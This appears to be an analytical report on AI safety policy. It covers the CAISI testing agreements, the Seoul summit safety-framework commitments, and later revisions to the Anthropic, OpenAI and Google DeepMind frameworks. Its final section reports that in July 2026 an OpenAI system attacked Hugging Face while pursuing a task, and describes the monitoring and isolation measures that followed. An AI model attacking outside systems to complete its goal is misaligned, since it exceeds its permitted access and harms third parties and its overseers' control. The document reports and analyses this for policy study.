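
In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign rules.

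The institute's testing work largely continued after it was renamed CAISI. Its remit still included making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic described continuing work with the centre and its British counterpart. CAISI had found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it had fixed them. The centre also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It could test those models without an agreement because their weights were public.

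By 2026, early government access to models had spread beyond these agreements. President Trump's voluntary order that June had the director of the National Security Agency, rather than CAISI, decide which models it covered.

### An alternative to mandatory testing?

A developer that wanted to avoid a law could point to the agreements as evidence that the government was already checking its models. OpenAI came fairly close to doing this in its letter opposing SB 1047, sent eight days before the agreements became public. The letter endorsed a bill to give the institute congressional backing, but making the institute permanent would not in itself oblige any company to use it.

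Anthropic signed an agreement of the same kind while telling Governor Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company could therefore sign and still want a binding law, so the agreements alone don't show what either company hoped to get from them. The timing doesn't show this either. California's legislature passed the bill that same week, but the companies must have started negotiating with the institute earlier.

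Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that the government had to learn how to test models before it could sensibly require tests, as Anthropic told NTIA in 2023. The joint tests built some of that capacity. The institute used what it learned about biological software in its second draft, which any developer or regulator could read.

This reply is convincing about the testers' skills, but they also need access to the models. In August 2024 only two developers had promised access, and either could presumably have withdrawn. A developer worried about what the institute might find could decline to sign, even though its models would most need an outside test.

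## Did the Seoul deadline produce frameworks that would not otherwise exist?

Only two developers signed voluntary testing agreements with the US institute in 2024. At the Seoul summit that May, sixteen companies each made an equally voluntary promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. No law required a framework at that point, so the companies' behaviour around that date is fairly good evidence of what a deadline can do by itself.

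### What the companies promised

The text is in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples;
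3. explain how it would keep risks within those thresholds, including how it would protect unreleased model weights;
4. set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all if it could not bring the risk down;
5. report publicly on how it was doing all this, and explain what part outsiders played in checking it.

The Seoul commitment is essentially METR's idea of a responsible scaling policy without the name. Companies could define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or how people would use the model, as long as somebody could assess whether a model had crossed them. Tech Monitor noted at the time that nobody had agreed on a common, precise definition. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different limits.

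A company could also change its approach later if it explained why, and it could withhold sensitive commercial information. The commitments covered only "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory with weaker models could argue that most of the duties did not yet apply to it, although the promise to publish had no such exception.

### Who published, and when

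Four companies joined the original sixteen later, and the table marks them with an asterisk. The UK government updated its page on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, to add new signatories. Some companies dated their frameworks only by month, so a few entries are ranges.

| Signatory | First publication | Days before 10 February 2025 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 510 | Before Seoul |
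| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 420 | Before Seoul |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | 269 | Before Seoul, by four days |
| Magic* | By 23 July 2024 | At least 202 | Well before the deadline |
| Naver | 2024 | At least 41 | Well before the deadline |
| Meta | Early February 2025 | 0–9 | Last two weeks |
| G42 | Early February 2025 | 0–9 | Last two weeks |
| Cohere | Early February 2025 | 0–9 | Last two weeks |
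| Microsoft | Early February 2025 | 0–9 | Last two weeks |
| Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | About 1 | Last two weeks |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 | 0 | Last two weeks, as a draft |
| Nvidia* | By the end of March 2025 | Up to 49 days after | Apparently late |
| IBM, Samsung | Other documents | – | Not counted by METR |
| Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI*, MiniMax* | None by December 2025 | – | Missing |

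The date for Amazon's framework comes from its file name, which ends in "2-7-final-2-9" and suggests that staff were still editing the day before the summit. Nvidia is among the missing companies in an earlier copy of the METR list that already includes xAI's draft, so it appears to have been late. IBM summarised the AI governance it already had, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

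Eight signatories published their first framework in the 265 days between the two summits, six of them in the final two weeks. An even spread over the whole period would have put about 0.4 of them in those two weeks (8 × 14 ÷ 265).

Nine of the original sixteen companies had a finished framework by the time the summit opened, and xAI had a draft. Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) judged that ten of the sixteen had not fully kept their promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. These are one campaigning group's opinions, but the gap between the two counts suggests that it was much easier to publish a document than to include everything the company had promised.

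Hardly any companies that missed the deadline published a framework later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December, and its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also has twelve. Once the summit was over, the remaining companies apparently felt little pressure to publish.

### xAI's unfinished draft

The clearest case of haste is xAI's eight-page draft, dated the day the summit opened (xAI, 2025). It applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limits on any model that xAI was then selling or training.

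The company planned to set limits on scores in standard tests, known as benchmarks, but had not decided what the limits would be. The draft has "X%" in place of a number, followed by an example in brackets.

| Test | Example limit | Score given for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best models |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
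| Finding errors in biology lab protocols | 20% | 38.4% for an average expert |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model |

The example limits may be less strict than they look, even though the best existing models had already exceeded some of them. xAI planned to compare Grok's performance with these limits as one of several checks on its safeguards, and it also planned to train Grok to refuse dangerous requests. A model that knows a lot of virology could therefore score below 15% by refusing to answer. Anthropic's first policy avoided this problem by counting abilities that somebody could cheaply restore after stealing the model.

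The draft also lacked the central promise from Seoul, which was not to build or release a model that exceeded its risk limits. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok stayed within the limits, but it allowed for releasing a model that exceeded one if the expected benefits outweighed the risks. It said it would temporarily shut a system down if running it would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, but this was a plan for emergencies. xAI also admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed".

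Some parts of xAI's document were more concrete. The company said it was most concerned about catastrophes in which weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure caused more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It also named the tests it was considering, which many other companies did not do.

xAI promised an updated version within three months, and repeated that promise in a second draft dated ten days later (xAI, 2025). *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported, based on The Midas Project's findings, that the 10 May deadline passed without a final version. The final framework is dated 20 August, 191 days after the summit, and still describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" (xAI, 2025).

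xAI's later dates are interesting because laws were involved by then. A renamed framework from xAI (2025) is dated 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect. The version that xAI (2026) dated 30 June 2026 uses terms from the EU's code of practice, and it came about a month before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. xAI may have had other reasons to revise. But the voluntary deadline got a draft with blanks in it, and the company then missed a date it had set for itself, whereas it had a new version ready just before the Californian law applied.

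### Meta's narrow definition of intolerable risk

Meta also published within days of the summit, but its framework does not look rushed. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes instead of a list of capabilities. For each outcome, it worked out threat scenarios (ways someone could cause the outcome) and then identified the abilities a model would need to make a scenario possible.

One of its biological and chemical outcomes is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skills. In one scenario, small groups of such people become able to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently. Suppose Meta's tests suggest that a new model would help them do this. What happens next depends on how much it would help:

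- If the model gives significant uplift but would not enable anyone to carry out a whole scenario, the risk is "high". Meta must reduce it before releasing the model externally.
- If the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, the risk is "critical". If Meta cannot reduce it, it stops development.

On paper this fulfils the hardest part of the Seoul promise. The weak point is the word "uniquely". The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, complained in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that the word's meaning was unclear and that its repeated use narrowed the thresholds. If a competitor's model already gives the same help, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable anything. That argument has some logic, because withholding a model achieves little when an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set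 the standard for all of them.

Meta also promised security measures for the most dangerous models only as far as they were technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A forum analysis, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, found that the commitment was very high-level and that the mitigations, where Meta described any, were unpromising.

The Center for AI Policy also objected that Meta's framework covered only deliberate misuse and ignored what AI agents might do by themselves. Meta could have avoided this omission by copying OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the omission seems to reflect a choice about which risks to accept responsibility for, not a lack of time.

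### Were the last-minute frameworks worse?

METR's comparison from March 2025 is the better test because it covers the first editions of most of the late frameworks. METR looked for nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, a testing schedule, accountability, and a process for updates. Adding up its results for each company gives the following totals.

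| Framework | When published | Elements present | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | 9 each | None |
| Magic | 2024 | 7 | Halting deployment, full-ability tests |
| Naver | 2024 | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, full-ability tests |
| G42, Microsoft | Last two weeks | 9 each | None |
| Meta | Last two weeks | 8 | Testing schedule |
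| Amazon | Last two weeks | 8 | Halting development |
| xAI (draft) | Last two weeks | 5 | Both halting conditions, full-ability tests, accountability |
| Cohere | Last two weeks | 3 | Thresholds, deployment safeguards, both halting conditions, full-ability tests, testing schedule |
| Nvidia | Apparently late | 3 | Thresholds, both halting conditions, full-ability tests, testing schedule, accountability |

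The three earliest frameworks necessarily have perfect scores because METR derived the nine elements from them in August 2024. A fairer comparison is between Magic and Naver, which published in 2024, months before the deadline, and the six companies that published in the last two weeks. Magic and Naver average six elements and the later group averages seven, so waiting until the deadline does not appear to have made frameworks less complete. The late frameworks varied greatly in quality, though, with Microsoft's and G42's at one end and Cohere's at the other.

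METR's elements also provide a rough check on whether companies kept the Seoul promise. Under it, a signatory should have thresholds and be willing to halt both development and deployment. In March 2025, only six of the twelve companies that had published frameworks included all of these central elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

Cohere and Nvidia scored low partly because of the risks they chose to cover. Cohere, a Canadian developer, concentrated on risks to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Nvidia included unlawful discrimination at scale alongside weapons and cyberattacks. These are reasonable concerns for a company, but the Seoul commitments, which Nvidia joined after the summit, call for frameworks focused on severe risks from frontier models.

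A framework can also include an element without doing it well. xAI gets credit for capability thresholds even though it had left the numbers blank. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) was far more specific. It rated each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and METR quotes its definitions for weapons. A model that helps an existing expert with a PhD develop a known threat is rated medium. A model that gives meaningful help with a known threat to somebody with, say, a science or engineering education is rated high. These definitions are about as precise as those in OpenAI's first framework.

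Stelling and her colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI tried to measure such differences. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They published quotations and reasons for each score. The median framework scored 18%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%.

Some of the results go against the charge of haste. One criterion was whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft, which had all published in the last two weeks, scored 25% each. No other company mentioned anything similar, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had had much longer to think about it.

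Both early and late frameworks were often vague. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions, including pausing development. They may have picked this up from governments, since the Seoul commitments repeatedly use "as appropriate".

The scores cover only written commitments, and the researchers checked mainly whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also acknowledged that scoring involves subjective judgement. The scores are a limited guide to the effects of haste because the study came out after SB 53 had become law, when several companies had already revised their frameworks. Anthropic's high score may owe as much to two years of revisions as to its early start.

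### What the late writers could copy

A company starting on a framework in late 2024 could draw on three complete frameworks, METR's comparison of them, and the British government's 2023 guide. METR also offered to help companies and has written example frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a brief on the components of safety frameworks in 2024. Stelling and her colleagues cite it for the usual contents: ways of identifying risks, thresholds, mitigations, commitments to pause, and governance. Meta and Amazon had also joined the Forum, so three of the companies that published in February 2025 were members alongside the early adopters. The UK AI Safety Institute's paper on emerging practices in safety frameworks appeared so close to the deadline that few companies can have used it for their first drafts.

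The borrowing is visible in places. Microsoft's four ratings have the same names as OpenAI's. Amazon called its triggers "Critical Capability Thresholds", very close to Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels". G42 covered all nine of METR's elements, although at first it monitored only for biological threats and cyberattacks.

Copying made the deadline easier to meet and probably explains why several late frameworks were so complete. It also makes completeness a weaker sign of effort, because a company could organize its framework around METR's nine elements and then do well when METR counted them. Meta's threat scenarios and xAI's benchmark limits were more original, with very different results.

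### What would have happened without the deadline?

The best evidence that the deadline mattered is how long the large companies waited to publish frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made the White House commitments in July 2023. In September, Microsoft's president told senators that the company had set its own standards. All three first published a framework for severe risks in February 2025, within days of each other.

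Fear of American law is a poor explanation for this timing. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 more than four months earlier, and President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order three weeks before the summit, so the US companies published just after legal pressure at home had fallen. European pressure remained, because the AI Act's duties were due to start in August 2025 and experts were drafting the code of practice. That may have made managers more willing to approve a framework, but the Act did not require them to publish one by 10 February.

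Membership of the Frontier Model Forum may also have helped. All six members had a framework by the time the Forum reviewed the practice in a later report. Membership can't be the whole explanation, though, since Cohere, G42 and xAI were not members and published in the same fortnight.

Some frameworks would have existed without the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, and when OpenAI reported its progress before the deadline, it simply pointed to the document it had published fourteen months earlier. Magic was not among the sixteen companies at Seoul but had a framework within about two months of that summit. In July 2025, with no such deadline, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released a detailed framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes its "yellow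 lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on development or release.

The deadline had little force. Six of the twenty signatories had published no framework ten months later, and they faced no legal penalty. Three of them, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, are Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) suggested that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because it is less prominent in their corporate culture and because China already regulates AI. China's rules require security assessments before release, but Zhang and colleagues note that they mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies made separate safety commitments, which included testing models before release.

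Mistral has no such excuse. Its reputation suffered when it came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but xAI, which had a framework, also received a failing grade. Mistral has since signed the EU's code, so it must give the AI Office a framework for any model in the systemic-risk category, though that framework would not necessarily be made public.

The Seoul deadline is probably why six more companies had a framework, or at least a draft, in February 2025. Whether those frameworks would exist today without it depends on the company. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI would probably have had to publish one by 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect, so the Seoul promise may have brought their publication forward by about eleven months. G42 and Cohere are less likely to meet the law's revenue and computing thresholds, so their frameworks are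 more likely to exist only because of Seoul.

This assumes that California would have passed the same law anyway. Senator Wiener's office promoted SB 53 as a way to write existing voluntary commitments into law, and Anthropic supported it partly because many developers already followed the practices it required. That argument would have been harder to make if only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a couple of smaller companies had published frameworks by 2025.

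## Did the frameworks loosen when the prospect of US federal rules receded?

If companies wrote their frameworks mainly to prevent a law, we would expect them to have relaxed the frameworks once the threat of one had receded. In the United States, that threat seemed to recede when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and again when President Trump took office and revoked the executive order on AI in January 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all revised their frameworks within seven months of the veto, so their old and new wording can be compared on the same points.

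### The first round of revisions

The second version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect sixteen days after the veto, loosened some requirements and tightened others. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company extended the longest gap between full tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin. Early signs of self-replication would now lead to further tests instead of automatically triggering level 3 safeguards. Anthropic tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also required staff to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold, whereas the first version had relied on tests specified in advance.

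Anthropic's reasons concerned method and workload. It said that testing every three months had pushed teams towards frequent tests rather than better ones, and that nobody could predict a safety margin with confidence. It also admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. A company that just wanted to do less could have given the same reasons, but it would have had little need to publish its lapses.

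Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, fifteen days after the change of president. It was mostly stricter than the first version, which had contained no firm commitments and so left little to loosen. The second version recommended a level of security for each dangerous capability and required a company body to approve a written safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a misuse threshold. The third version, in September 2025, extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

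OpenAI's revision of 15 April 2025 fits the prediction best.

| Subject | OpenAI, December 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Low, medium, high, critical | High and critical only |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | High or lower after safeguards | The same standard of safeguards, for models with critical capabilities |
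| Main hazards | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| If a rival is less careful | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards |

The new condition for release may make little difference in practice, because the 2023 rating already took safeguards into account. But OpenAI had described what a medium rating meant for each hazard, while the word "sufficiently" in the new condition leaves more to the decision-maker's judgement. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons and most kinds of autonomy to a list of research subjects without thresholds. It did add a requirement that staff write a report on whether the safeguards for a high-capability model are good enough, and it made self-improvement a separate hazard.

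### Clauses about less careful rivals

The clause about rivals attracted the most attention because it seems to let OpenAI lower its standards when a competitor is careless. It applies if another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened. It could then relax its requirements only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

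Anthropic had such clauses earlier. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by GovAI, trace how they grew.

| Framework | When the company may do less | What it must do in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | No comparable duty to lobby for rules |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate |
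| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change and remain more protective than the rival |

Anthropic widened its clause on careless rivals in October 2024, before the presidential election, and probably drafted the change while SB 1047 was still pending. METR had suggested an exception of this kind in 2023. Developers were therefore preparing for careless rivals before US federal rules became less likely. A national law would have given them less reason to do so, because it would have bound their rivals too.

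### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic made the largest change, thirteen months after the executive order ended. In its earlier policy, it had promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause alone if necessary. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which lists the measures it plans to take whatever others do and, separately, a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry.

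| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards were inadequate | Promised only in certain competitive situations |
| Existing level 3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Protecting model weights from states | Expected at later levels | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that automates research | A first threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher, and a second at a dramatic acceleration of progress | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of progress |
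| Hazards | Included radiological and nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks under assessment | Those removed; sabotage by a model added |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models that only staff use |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific goals, which are not binding |

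The remaining promises to delay depend on a model being "highly capable". In the July 2026 version, that means either that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably doubled the speed of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

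Once Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, it must delay in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then waits until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It then waits until its own protections are at least as good.

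If one careful competitor and one careless one are both close behind, neither promise requires Anthropic to delay. Anthropic is not far enough ahead for the first to apply, and the careless competitor rules out the second. This is probably the most dangerous of these situations. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause.

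Later revisions were smaller. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. In July, Anthropic promised to show the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance as before, but it also promised to disclose each redaction in the public version.

The roadmap has produced some results. By April Anthropic had launched its planned research projects on unusually strong security. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months early. The system was meant to match or beat what the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme could find together, and Anthropic itself judged whether it did.

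### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the restructuring, all drawn from its review of the original policy: test results were ambiguous, the political climate was anti-regulatory, and no single company could put the later safeguards in place. Together, these meant it could not meet the later requirements alone or count on governments to require them of everyone. On the safeguards, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thinks such protection will probably need help from national security agencies.

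Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated their purpose.

Anthropic thus gives the political climate as one of its reasons, which seems to confirm the prediction. But Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, denied that a recent loss of hope for regulation had prompted it. He said the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws, above all the pressure on staff to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities. He had known for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely, and he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

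The outlook for regulation may still have mattered. Early 2025, a year before the rewrite, was just after the change of administration. Karnofsky also accepted that a strict policy might make more sense if there were broad political support for slowing AI down. His account of what prompted the rewrite is persuasive, but the old promises would have been easier to keep if a law had also bound Anthropic's competitors.

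On the pre-emption view, a company drops its promises because it no longer has a law to head off. But a company that had wanted a law might also drop its promises, because they had failed to produce one. One defender of the rewrite had argued in 2023 that RSPs would work by turning into regulation. He now thought this extremely unlikely, and said that the new version relied on transparency instead. Either reason would lead to weaker commitments, so the loosening of the policy does not show which one applied.

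### GovAI's assessment and the critics

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible alarm, whereas a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead would not get the same reaction. However, they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception for rivals had always made the promise conditional.

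They saw three options for a company in Anthropic's position. It could keep the promise and eventually fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and that it had promised a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost was comparable.

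Their main criticisms were that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. They added that Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation, because a collective action problem needs a rule that applies to every company.

Other critics were much less forgiving. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy would bind the company, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. They saw the promise to pause as the whole point of the policy, so they did not accept its removal as an ordinary revision. Karnofsky replied that he had expected from the start that such a new kind of policy would change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

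The critics have the stronger argument about how the promise sounded. Karnofsky himself accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that the promise was binding. Whether keeping it would have made anyone safer depends on what competitors and governments would have done during a pause.

Several critics also objected to treating political will as something a company can't influence. They thought Anthropic should have said loudly that competition was forcing it to abandon useful safeguards and that governments needed to step in. Without such a statement, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company regrets the absence of a law or is content with it.

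### Receding rules or approaching thresholds?

The three developers responded differently to the same change in Washington. Google DeepMind tightened its framework within weeks, OpenAI loosened parts of its own within three months, and Anthropic kept its central promise for another year. If the developers had been keeping their commitments because of the threat of federal law, the commitments would probably have weakened at more similar times. This is only moderate evidence against the pre-emption view, because revisions take months and the companies may have read the politics differently.

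Anthropic's changes follow another pattern more closely. It tended to relax a rule as the rule was about to become difficult or expensive:

- It lengthened the testing interval after missing the three-month deadline.
- In May 2025, the month it activated level 3 security, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the people that this security had to stop. Before that, it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state.
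- On 10 February 2026 it said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold.

The last example was probably less serious than it looks. Reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it was controlling the risk of a model pursuing its own aims, and it had already begun publishing reports on that subject for its newest models. Still, given the sequence, the approach of a demanding requirement seems to explain the timing better than events in Washington do.

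Companies also made some of these changes because they had learned which rules were badly designed. They learn this by trying to follow the rules, usually as their models approach the thresholds. This makes it hard to tell whether a company changed a rule because it was flawed or because the change was convenient. Anthropic's reasons are most convincing where it replaced a rule with something at least as demanding, as it did with the preset tests, and least convincing where it removed a duty without replacing it.

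Anthropic stressed competition most, arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. But it also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a conflict between safety and competition that it expected to face. Anthropic's explanation is compatible with the pre-emption view, since a company may find competition a more respectable reason to give than the end of a political threat.

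State and EU law complicate the answer. By the time Anthropic published version 3.0, California's SB 53 was in force and the EU's duties had applied for six months. Both require developers to disclose how they handle risk, and disclosure is also the part of its policy that Anthropic made stricter. Williams and Freund note that the policy's risk reports contain broadly the information that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already require companies to provide. Anthropic gave up its promises to pause alone on the terms of its old policy and to protect its weights from the most capable states, and neither law requires a company to do either.

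The revisions may have matched the law because regulation was keeping the disclosure parts of the frameworks in place. Equally, both may reflect what companies found easy to do, because companies had lobbied for laws that mainly required disclosure. Anthropic had also published a report on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, before SB 53 passed, and found it useful.

Anthropic had already put its legal obligations into a separate compliance document, so fear of fines under SB 53 is a poor explanation for the weaker promises.

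### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's next revision began for a different reason. In July 2026 an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused some of its work on advanced models that could run code or reach the internet, and then isolated such work more strictly. A new monitoring system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this system added about 20% to the computing power required.

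On 18 August OpenAI said it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said the tighter measures were not solely a response to the attack and that its models were also reaching the framework's upper thresholds. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model as critical for the first time. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

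No new federal statute required any of this. The European Commission had gained the power to fine developers on 2 August, but that date had been known for two years, and OpenAI announced the rewrite only after the attack and its early findings about Astra. An incident that harmed the company itself seems to have prompted more change in a few weeks than the distant prospect of law had in the previous year. The incident also made a law more likely, so the two pressures were soon hard to separate. Three weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

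*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained.

OpenAI changed its practices before it changed the document. Its *Safety* page lists no new framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 5 November, still using the old ratings, the company gave a few approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding software vulnerabilities and testing how attackers could use them. It rated that model critical too, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The 2023 framework might have allowed the release, because it counted restricting a model to trusted users as a safeguard that could lower the rating.

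Outside scrutiny increased in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

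Anthropic was also under pressure that month. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says the company had activated part of its policy shortly before selling shares to the public. The Future of Life Institute was criticising it for racing towards AI that can build itself. In the same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily towards them. He was again presenting voluntary measures as a step towards law, nine months after his company had cited an anti-regulatory climate as a reason to promise less.
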